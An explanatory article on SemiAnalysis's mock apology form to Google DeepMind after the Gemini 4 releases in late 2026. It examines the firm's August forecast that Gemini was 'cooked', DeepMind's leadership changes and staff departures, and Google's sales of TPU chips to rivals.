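# SemiAnalysis's apology to Google DeepMind after Gemini 4 (November 2026)

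## What happened, and who are SemiAnalysis and Google DeepMind?

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and artificial intelligence, apologised to Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models. On 7 August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) had written for the firm, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, that DeepMind was no longer among the leading AI developers and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". Google then released four models of a new generation, Gemini 4, in about seven weeks. SemiAnalysis made its apology as a joke, posting a mock "Google Apology Form" with tick boxes on the social network X. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chairman, accepted it in the same spirit.

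The fullest account of the exchange is *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* ("To apologise to Gemini, please queue up", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. The exchange began when Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher whose team works on training Gemini, posted a message thanking SemiAnalysis for the motivation. He wrote that his team had printed the August article and kept it on their desks as a daily reminder of how things stood. He granted that some of the problems in it had been real at the time, but added that times change. SemiAnalysis reposted his message with the completed form. A few hours later Hassabis reposted the form, accepted the apology, and teased the firm for not ticking the box for having underestimated the people at Google DeepMind.

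ifanr dated the whole exchange to 20 November in an article it published shortly after 5 p.m. Beijing time that day. It was then about 1 a.m. in California, so the form most likely went up on 19 November, California time. Google had released Neon, the latest of the four models, on 18 November.

The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the August article with three others, had already apologised to Google publicly, in his own name, more than two weeks before the form appeared. He changed his mind around the turn of the month because of test results for Carbon, the second Gemini 4 model, which had just taken first place in several rankings. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, one of these was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single score. The form was a later, funnier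 version of his apology, and Douillard's post gave the firm an occasion for it.

The August article had also spread beyond one team at Google. On 12 November Melvin Johnson, then in charge of the later stages of Gemini's training, opened a talk with it at a conference for AI engineers, according to 凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), a longer copy of the same article on a Chinese news portal.

### The form and the missing word

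Sports fans often joke by handing a mock apology form to anyone who wrote off a player too early. On its form, SemiAnalysis ticked excuses saying that it had only followed what people were saying on X, and that a roommate who works at Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, had persuaded it that Gemini was finished. It also ticked that it had not read the model card, the document in which a developer describes how it trained a model, how the model scored on tests and what its limits are.

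The joke about the model card has some basis, since the card for Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, is only 14 pages long, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (the safety report beside it has 217). The joke about gossip also has some basis, since the August article relied on "industry chatter" for its estimate of an earlier Google model that had not yet come out. But none of the boxes is a real explanation of why the forecast was wrong, and the form should not be read as a considered retraction.

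In the last line of the form, SemiAnalysis told Hassabis that it had been wrong about Gemini 4 and wanted to take back one word. It then deleted "is" from its headline, changing "Gemini is cooked" to "Gemini cooked".

The pun rests on two opposite meanings in current English slang. Someone who *is cooked* is beyond rescue, while someone who *cooks*, or *is cooking*, is doing something extremely well. Removing "is" from the headline turns "cooked" into an ordinary past tense, so the sentence means that Gemini did extremely well. The August headline had already used both meanings, saying that Gemini was cooked while GCP, Google's cloud computing business, was cooking. Logan Kilpatrick of Google picked up the pun in a reply on X, where he professed nothing but love for SemiAnalysis, called the article a superficial take, and insisted that the Gemini team was cooking. In November SemiAnalysis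 used the verb in the same positive sense.

Taken literally, the correction covers only the quality of the Gemini 4 models. SemiAnalysis did not retract the half of the headline about the cloud business, or what it had written about researchers leaving and how Google allocates its chips. Douillard had just conceded that some of the criticism was fair.

### SemiAnalysis

Patel founded SemiAnalysis and is its chief executive. In 2023 it was still a semiconductor blog that Patel wrote with Daniel Nishball, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*. SemiAnalysis now says on its website that it has more than 180,000 subscribers, and describes itself as a bridge between the semiconductor industry and business. Some of the newsletter is free and some is for paying readers.

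The firm also sells data. Its main products are what the trade calls models, which in this case means detailed sets of estimates and forecasts about an industry and has nothing to do with AI models. The list on the website includes models for memory chips, for chip factories and for the machines inside those factories. Two others matter for the August article:

- The Tokenomics Model estimates what AI companies earn. From it came the figure that Gemini was bringing in revenue at a rate of $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. It also splits the AI revenue of the big cloud platforms by the company whose model the customer is using.
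- The Accelerator Model estimates how many AI chips of each type manufacturers will produce in each quarter until 2030, and who will get them.

Investors are among the intended buyers. Kan and colleagues quote from an "institutional note" that the firm had sent to Tokenomics subscribers on 9 July, forecast how much chip sales will add to Google's earnings per share, and compare their growth forecast for Google Cloud with the consensus of bank analysts. Several passages end by referring the reader to a product that has the full numbers. A bold public verdict is good advertising for a firm like this, but SemiAnalysis had given its paying clients much the same view a month earlier, so it did not invent the view to get attention for the August article.

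A more serious limit is that the firm knows hardware supply best. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview, Patel said that logic chips, memory and electric power hold AI back. An outsider can gain a real advantage on these subjects by patiently counting factories, contracts and deliveries. This helps less in predicting how good a laboratory's next model will be, because chip supply affects a model's quality but doesn't determine it.

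SemiAnalysis had earlier drawn criticism for a forecast that favored Google. In 2023, before Google had released any Gemini model, Patel and Nishball predicted that Gemini would beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by a wide margin because Google had so much more computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that Google had got "that SemiAnalysis guy" to publish its internal marketing chart. Patel answered that the data came from one of Google's suppliers and that his firm had drawn the chart itself. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by Harrison Dupré, objected that the training process and data quality matter as well as computing power.

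The firm therefore does not habitually criticize Google. In both years it based its view of Google's models largely on Google's chips. In 2023 it was struck by how many chips Google had, and in 2026 by how many Google was letting competitors have.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The company became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

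Gemini is Google DeepMind's family of AI models, which work with text, images, sound, video and computer code. Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot app, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to a message to staff from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The main rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

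Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Argon came out at the end of September 2026, Carbon at the end of October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. According to Kapila's *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon*, Google intends Carbon for long, demanding projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday tasks, and Neon for work in between. Earlier generations had plainer labels, including "Pro" for the large flagship models and "Flash" for the smaller, faster ones.

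Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory from day to day. On 5 August, two days before the SemiAnalysis article, he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. He reports directly to Pichai and is responsible for the Gemini models, frontier research, and the Gemini app.

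The change was less abrupt than it looked from outside. Two people told Albergotti (2026) that Hassabis had been handing the Gemini work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year (*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Five sources told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had begun overseeing model development more than a year earlier (*Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, carried by The Indian Express). SemiAnalysis addressed its apology form to Hassabis, the laboratory's best-known figure, although Kavukcuoglu was in charge of the models it was apologising about.

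### What "frontier" and "state of the art" mean

The August article called DeepMind "no longer a frontier lab". A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are at or near the highest level anyone has reached, though there is no agreed cut-off. Hassabis had offered his own definition in a July 2026 essay that proposed a standards body for advanced AI within the US government. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the body would govern any company that produces a frontier model, and technical benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) would determine which models those are. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *GoogleはAI競争に負けたのか*, describes a frontier lab as a laboratory that develops the most advanced AI models.

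These readings can give different answers for the same company. If the test is a pass mark, ten companies can be frontier labs at once, including the one in eighth place. Under a test of closeness to the leader, a company can drop out even while its models improve, if others improve faster. SemiAnalysis clearly meant distance from the leaders, since Kan and colleagues put Gemini in eighth or ninth place and wrote that the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic had widened dramatically.

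State of the art, or SOTA, means the best result anyone has achieved so far, either on one test or overall. The difference matters for judging the forecast. Records on single tests change hands often, and a model can lead in coding while it trails in factual knowledge. Being the best overall is much harder, and it also depends on which ranking is used, because each one weights skills differently. The forecast was that Google would not reach the state of the art *again*. The earlier peak was November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was, according to the article, arguably the best model in the world, which suggests that the forecast meant the best overall.

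### How a model comes about

A model of this kind is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of setting them. The model works through huge amounts of text and other data, predicting each piece from the ones before it. In text, the pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the penalty is about 0.69, and if it gave it a 1% chance, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this across the whole body of data.

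Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge, but the model is not yet much use as an assistant. It continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question with more questions. **Post-training** is the later stages of training, which teach the model to follow instructions, write working software, or carry out a long task as an agent, which means taking many steps on its own and using other programs.

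Much of post-training today is **reinforcement learning** (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Suppose it tries the same programming problem eight times and three of the programs work. Training makes the choices that led to those three more likely and the choices that led to the other five less likely. In this set-up the model learns from differences between the scores, so it learns nothing if all eight programs work. For that reason Google's team replaces a task with a harder one once the model reliably gets full marks on it, as 凤凰网 explains. Douillard's team works on doing this at a larger scale. SemiAnalysis had pointed to departures from Google's reinforcement learning teams in particular, so the printout on those desks was a criticism of their own part of the company.

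### Chips and the cloud

All of these stages need **compute**, the chips and running time available to train and run AI models. Most AI developers rely heavily on graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs an alternative specifically for AI, the **Tensor Processing Unit** (TPU), and trained Gemini 4 Argon on TPUs. It also rents TPUs to other companies and has recently begun to sell them.

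**Google Cloud**, or GCP (Google Cloud Platform), is the business that does the renting. Its customers use Google's computers over the internet instead of buying their own. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $24.8 billion, up 82% from a year before, according to 一色. Thomas Kurian, who heads it, wants TPUs to become general-purpose infrastructure for customers as different as the investment firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy. Anthropic is also a customer, and Kan and colleagues estimate that it already rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs. Google Cloud in turn offers its clients Anthropic's Claude models alongside Gemini. Kurian has defended selling computing power to a direct competitor of Gemini as the natural consequence of being a platform company.

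DeepMind's researchers need TPUs to train the next Gemini, but Google also needs them to serve users of the current one, and its cloud customers are waiting for them too. ifanr observes that selling the chips is good business for the company as a whole. But it can leave researchers without the chips they need to run experiments.

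## What did SemiAnalysis claim about DeepMind in August 2026?

SemiAnalysis published its assessment of DeepMind on 7 August, two days after Google changed DeepMind's leadership, and the article opens with that change. Hassabis had stepped back, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google Brain, was leaving to start a research company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had co-led Gemini. Kan and colleagues took the departures as a sign that these people were not excited about Google's next flagship model, which the article called Gemini 4 Pro.

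Anyone can read the article as far as a heading that reads "Be Careful What you Wish For". The rest is behind a paywall. The free part makes six main claims that later events can test:

1. DeepMind is no longer a frontier lab.
2. Its odds of reaching the state of the art again are zero.
3. Gemini is in eighth or ninth place, and Gemini 4 will not reverse the decline.
4. The AI labs of Meta and SpaceX will probably pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026.
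5. Google has silently cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro.
6. Google Cloud's yearly revenue growth will exceed 100%.

The claim of zero odds is the boldest. It has no end date, so any later Google model that led the field would refute it. Further down the page, Kan and colleagues wrote the slightly more cautious "basically zero". Birchtree's *How cooked is Gemini?*, a reply on a personal blog, agreed that Google had released nothing like a frontier model in 2026, but argued that the verdict was overdramatic because opinion about who was winning had changed so often in the past couple of years.

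### The July note and the state of the models

Much of the case against Gemini's models comes from the note SemiAnalysis had sent to paying clients on 9 July. It starts with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and, according to the note, forced Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. That month, SemiAnalysis itself wrote of "win after win" for DeepMind and for Google's cloud and chip businesses.

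By July SemiAnalysis thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled far ahead. In its note, the firm called Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, a total flop. Gemini 3.5 Pro was not out yet, but according to industry gossip it was roughly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. SemiAnalysis had called both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 state of the art the previous November, so the rumour implied that Google's next large model would be about eight months behind. The firm ranked a model at that level below GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and well below Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also said that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named "Doug".

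The forecast about Meta and SpaceX also comes from the note. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), published the day the firm sent the note, reviews the first year of Meta's rebuilt AI organisation, and its subtitle includes "some advice for Google DeepMind".

In the four weeks between the note and the article, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kan and colleagues judged it generally worse than Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and the best Chinese open models. So by their account, Meta and SpaceX were already ahead of Google's newest model in August. It was not yet clear whether they would still be ahead in December, after Gemini 4.

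The ranking of eighth or ninth is based on a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It fairly describes what Google had on sale, but it is a poorer guide to what DeepMind could build, because Google's new releases that summer came from the cheaper Flash line. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July, Pichai (2026) had told investors that customers liked Flash for its balance of performance and cost, that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, and that pretraining of Gemini 4 had begun.

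Sixteen days later Kan and colleagues reported, without naming a source, that Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro. They dismissed the talk about Gemini 4 as "coping". There was probably little evidence about the finished model yet. They inferred their forecast from earlier models, staff departures and how Google was using its chips.

### API traffic

One piece of evidence in the article is Google's reported count of the tokens its models process through its API (application programming interface), which software developers use to send requests directly to a model. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave the figures for the first two quarters in the table, and Pichai's July remarks gave the figure for the third.

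| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Added in the quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q 2025 | 10 billion | – | – |
| 1Q 2026 | 16 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| 2Q 2026 | 22 billion | 6 billion | 38% |

Kan and colleagues presented the fall in quarterly growth from 60% to 38% as a marked slowdown, and estimated that growth in Gemini's API revenue had slowed too. The percentages are right, but Google added the same 6 billion tokens a minute in both quarters. The second increase is a smaller percentage only because it starts from a larger base. Adding the same amount each quarter was still disappointing in a market where the leaders were growing exponentially, but it doesn't show that customers were turning away.

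On the same call, Pichai offered another explanation for the slowdown, saying that Google was "supply constrained" and could not meet demand. As an executive, he had an obvious motive for saying so. If this was true, the slowdown was evidence of a chip shortage rather than weak models. Growth was 40% in the following quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

Google's platform for business customers, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex), was doing much better, which Kan and colleagues credited to other companies' models, such as Claude.

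### People and culture

The article first attributed the decline to the loss of researchers. According to the July note, most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers had recently left, along with John Jumper and Noam Shazeer. Kan and colleagues concluded that Google, which had made most of the discoveries behind today's language models, could no longer keep top talent.

SemiAnalysis described a standard pattern for leaving DeepMind, in which a well-known researcher quits, raises billions from outside investors and Google's own venture capital arm, and spends the money on Nvidia chips rented from Google Cloud. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, set the pattern with his company Ineffable Intelligence. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner in June. The Spanish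 technology site Xataka remarked that Google was losing talent and gaining customers.

This pattern makes the August departures weaker evidence. Someone who can raise billions for their own laboratory has a strong reason to leave, whatever they think of Gemini 4. The loss of reinforcement learning staff is better evidence because it bears directly on Google's ability to do a stage of training that every leading lab depends on.

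Kan and colleagues did not blame individuals, however. They blamed a culture that they called "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid", and gave these examples:

- DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google did not allow its release for fear of disrupting its main business.
- Thibault Sottiaux left in July 2024 after nine years at Google and DeepMind, co-led OpenAI's first team for coding agents, and now runs its coding product, Codex.
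- In July 2025 Google did a deal for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and had little to show for it a year later.

All of these events happened before November 2025, when, the article says, Google arguably had the best model in the world. So the same culture had not stopped Google from reaching the top. It could still have made Google slower to respond afterwards, but that is a weaker claim than a claim of zero odds.

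SemiAnalysis was also more forgiving of bureaucracy at Meta. Two weeks earlier, in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) had described Meta's infrastructure organisation as bloated with middle managers. They still thought Meta's AI lab had many of the right ingredients to return to the frontier.

### The missing conviction

SemiAnalysis wrote in its July note that Google lacked the "religious conviction" needed to build recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it thought Google's rivals had that conviction. In RSI, an AI model helps to make a better model, which then helps to make an even better one. A company that expects this process to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at everything, has good reason to put every available chip into research now. A company that doubts this would see the same spending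 as reckless.

Alberto gave a more charitable explanation of Google's behaviour in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, arguing that Hassabis doubted coding agents would reach AGI by automating AI research and was betting instead on models that can simulate the real world. Alberto called this informed speculation. If this is right, Google was acting on its own conviction, though it would still have fallen behind in the race that SemiAnalysis was judging.

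### Chips sold to rivals

Kan and colleagues drew their main evidence for the lack of conviction from Google's chips, the topic in the article closest to the firm's expertise. They argued that AI progress depends on compute and that the labs that believe in AGI are desperate for more of it. Google has more compute than almost anyone and is selling a large part of it to Gemini's strongest competitors.

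SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. The figure covers only outright sales, not the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents or the hundreds of thousands more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta over the same six quarters. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's total commitment at more than a million TPUs, with over 400,000 to be bought and over 600,000 to be rented.

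Kan and colleagues conceded that buying chips years ahead is frightening and expensive, especially for a company without a fast-growing, profitable API business, but they objected to the terms on which Google sold. They saw Meta and SpaceX renting out spare computers while keeping the option of taking them back for their own researchers. Google had signed long contracts, so DeepMind had no hope of getting the chips back.

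Two other SemiAnalysis articles explain the contrast. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) had argued in July that Meta was not giving up on its own models by starting to rent out computing power. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) described deals with a 90-day cancellation policy. The article assumed that SpaceX would sell only half of the computing power it adds in 2027 and leave the rest to its own AI teams. It presented the cancellation policy mainly as protection for the customer, and the policy helps SpaceX's researchers only if SpaceX can cancel too. Google was one of the customers, so it was renting computing power from a competitor while selling its own.

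A share of shipments also isn't enough to tell how much compute DeepMind has. 博阳 (2026), in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, an account of the SemiAnalysis article for the Chinese company Tencent, describes one of the article's charts as showing a sharp fall in DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute. If that share fell from 40% to 30% while the total doubled, DeepMind would have 50% more compute than before. Whether that is enough depends on how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are growing, and sales to Anthropic both leave less compute for DeepMind and strengthen a rival.

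Kan and colleagues portrayed Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as the winner of an internal fight over chips. They quoted his remarks about "general purpose infrastructure" and being a "platform company" as proof that he does not believe in AGI. The remarks match an April interview, Berman's *Google Cloud CEO* (2026), in which Kurian also gave reasons for selling chips that the article leaves out. Asked why Google did not hoard its chips, he answered that it has to make money to fund its AI work, and that it always balances outside sales against its own needs. He added that suppliers offer Google better terms because its outside customers make its orders larger.

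Kurian, who runs the cloud business, was defending it and would not say in detail how Google divides the chips. As a rough guide, Kurian said that the business takes about half of Alphabet's capital, a growing share, and that Gemini and Google's other models account for a significant part of its growth. If outside sales pay for more chips, or make them cheaper, they do not reduce DeepMind's supply one for one. Kurian said in the interview that an executive team with Pichai makes the decisions. According to 一色, Pichai had said in July that compute for competing at the frontier was the top priority. The article's account of who won is a guess based on the reorganisation, and Kan and colleagues hedged it with "likely".

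### Gemini's revenue against the cloud's

SemiAnalysis then explained why Google would make this choice. It forecast that by the end of 2027, Google Cloud would be earning over $73 billion a year from AI services based on other companies' models or run by other companies on Google's computers. Sales of TPU systems would add another $120 billion. SemiAnalysis rounded the $193 billion total to $200 billion and compared it with its estimate for Gemini in the second quarter of 2026, $12 billion a year. Kan and colleagues concluded that Google's managers had accepted losing long-term competitiveness at the frontier in return for short-term profit.

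The comparison makes the gap look far larger than it was because it sets an estimate for mid-2026 against forecasts for the end of 2027. For TPU sales, the article's own figures allow a fairer comparison. Google sold about $1.2 billion of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $4.8 billion a year. Gemini was earning two and a half times that much at the time.

Gemini would also grow by the end of 2027. If its revenue rose 38% a quarter, as its API traffic had just done, it would go from $12 billion to about $83 billion in six quarters. At half that growth rate, it would reach about $34 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, because revenue may not follow traffic, but either would put the ratio well below sixteen to one.

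Kan and colleagues expected Google Cloud to keep 35 to 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. But SemiAnalysis had called the cloud's margins inflated in another article, because Google does not charge the cost of training DeepMind's models to that part of the business. A model's direct revenue also doesn't capture its full value to Google. Xataka pointed out that Google needs a strong Gemini for its search engine and for its contract to supply Apple's Siri.

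The growth forecast for Google Cloud follows from the chip sales. Google books the full price of each TPU system as revenue, about $35 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. Without the $1.2 billion of systems, the cloud business would have grown by about 73% in the second quarter instead of 82%. Kan and colleagues counted more than $150 billion of undelivered TPU orders and expected over $250 billion more in the coming quarters. They forecast that deliveries would push growth in 2027 "into the mid 100s", which 博阳 reads as about 150%. Bank analysts expected 64%.

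The arithmetic is plausible. Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue was about $99 billion annualized, so $120 billion of TPU sales in a year would more than double it without any other growth. At $35 billion a gigawatt, those sales would come to about 3.4 gigawatts. The chip designer Broadcom had disclosed in a securities filing that it would supply Anthropic with roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The forecast required chip sales to rise about 25-fold in a year and a half, but signed contracts supported much of it, whereas the forecast about Gemini 4 had no comparable support.

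According to 一色, SemiAnalysis compared Google with IBM, which gave up personal computers for mainframes and consulting, and with Intel, which retreated from the bold plans of its former chief executive Pat Gelsinger. Both had protected their profits but weakened their later position by doing so. 一色 also reports that the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts a day after the article appeared. O'Reilly compared Google with George Westinghouse, who won the contest to spread electricity through the economy although Thomas Edison had been the pioneer. O'Reilly did not dispute that Google had fallen behind, but questioned how much that matters if cheap, widely available AI turns out to be the better business.

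### The best case for DeepMind

Kan and colleagues also gave the strongest argument they could find against their own forecast. They argued that the old arrangement was not working and that DeepMind had very little chance of catching up under its old leaders. The new leaders could start afresh, and might even buy a young laboratory such as SSI or Thinking Machines, mainly for its staff. With a new team, DeepMind would have better odds of reaching the frontier.

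SemiAnalysis rejected this because it thought neither Dean nor Shazeer had been the problem. It expected the culture to outlast the people who left and absorb any newcomers. Google had already tried buying a laboratory for its talent when it bought DeepMind, and SemiAnalysis thought the results after twelve years showed that this had failed.

The rebuttal is a good argument against the idea of a fresh start, because Kavukcuoglu, the new head, had already co-led Gemini. But the best case that Kan and colleagues chose to answer depends on new people changing the company. They did not consider the simpler possibility that the remaining researchers were already training a much better model on the chips they had.

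## What was known about Google's difficulties at the time?

Many people besides Kan and colleagues thought that Google had fallen behind. Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Bloomberg spoke to ten or more people with inside knowledge of the work on Gemini, Reuters to seven, Axios to about six and Fortune to four. Nearly all were anonymous, so some may have spoken to more than one reporter. They broadly agreed that Google's next flagship model was late mainly because it was not good enough at writing code.

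### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's lead after Gemini 3 did not last long. It released an improved version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, but by April Anthropic was previewing a much stronger model, Claude Mythos. That month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

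Google meant Gemini 3.5 Pro to be its reply. It announced the model on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. The technology site Android Authority reported that employees were already using the model and that Google hoped to release it the following month. According to Tom's Guide's *Google : son IA la plus puissante a 3 mois de retard* (2026), Google promised that the model would take in up to two million tokens at once and write better code.

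Only the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash came out at the conference. Five days later it ranked ninth for text and tenth for web programming on Arena.ai, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. Within the text ranking it was first in mathematics but 31st in coding, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026). This gap suggests that Google had a particular problem with coding rather than a model that was weak overall.

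Google then missed its June date for 3.5 Pro. Late that month it added more programming examples to the training data, but the results were disappointing, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 16 July. Staff also saw problems with hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and with tasks that take many steps. Tom's Guide reported that some teams talked about abandoning the existing pretrained base models and starting again.

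Bloomberg described 3.5 Pro as months behind schedule, although it was barely two weeks past the end of June. Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) said many people had expected Google to unveil the model at the May conference, so Bloomberg was presumably counting from then or from an earlier internal target. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket still put the chance of a release by the end of July as high as 81%, but July ended without one.

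Nolan counted three missed deadlines, including one in mid-July, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Fortune, 10 August 2026). Google had meanwhile released three more Flash models. Alexandr Wang, a senior executive at Meta, responded on X with "Gemini who?", according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Axios saw some sense in the releases, however, because many companies were alarmed by their AI bills and wanted cheaper models.

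Micah Hill-Smith, who co-founded and runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI (which makes Grok) and one or two Chinese laboratories. That would put Google sixth or seventh among AI developers, slightly higher than SemiAnalysis placed it but still well behind the leaders.

### The departures

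The most prominent researchers began to leave in June. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, announced that he was going to OpenAI, and a day later John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday.

Shazeer had left Google once before. He helped build LaMDA, its early chatbot, in 2021, and quit in frustration when the company was slow to turn it into a product. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal to license technology from his start-up, Character.ai, for a reported $2.7 billion. He is also thought to have written an anonymous memo during his first stint there that criticised Google as bureaucratic, slow and afraid of risk. Kahn spoke to current and former staff and concluded that the criticism was still valid in 2026.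 SemiAnalysis's complaint about Google's culture was therefore not new, and people inside the company shared it.

Jumper's departure is weaker evidence about Gemini. His main work was AlphaFold and other AI for biology, and two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. According to 一色, the Financial Times reported at the end of July that Google had broken up the dedicated AlphaFold team. These events suggest that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind, but an outsider could infer little from them about how good its next language model would be.

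Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his move by late June. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that he had left for money and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which would be worse news for Google. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the wider exodus to aggressive recruiting by rivals and frustration at being behind, but said many people also hoped to get very rich by joining OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

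Dean left Google on 5 August after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, with Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le. Google is a founding investor and will supply the company with cloud services, so the parting was friendlier than Shazeer's move to OpenAI. Even so, three people who had co-led Gemini had left in about seven weeks.

In response to questions about the exodus, Google told Axios in July that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. These figures are useful evidence against the impression that everyone was leaving. But they count a junior engineer's departure the same as that of the co-lead of Gemini, and they end five weeks before Dean left.

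### The reorganisation of 5 August

Google presented its change of leadership as a way for Hassabis to give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI while Koray Kavukcuoglu ran the models and products. In a message to staff that day, Pichai said he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. The message was upbeat, but Pichai admitted that Google needed to improve in some areas and wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis, in his own message to staff, said the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu, "as they have been for a while", and praised the progress on Gemini 4. Neither man mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June.

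Outsiders were much gloomier. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* called the reorganisation the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, predicted on X that more talent would leave, and Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at the company, wrote that it was "so over". In The Watershed's *And Then There Were Two* (2026), Mark Pesce described Hassabis as "kicked upstairs", with three titles and no operational control. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected, although the company had announced them on the same day.

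Many staff in London thought DeepMind was losing independence. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and became a senior vice president instead of DeepMind's chief executive. One engineer told Nolan that a lot of colleagues were upset about losing both Hassabis and some of their separation from the parent company. Google denied that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and freedom in research. But two sources in the Reuters report said that employees learned at a staff meeting on 6 August that some teams were moving from DeepMind into Google proper.

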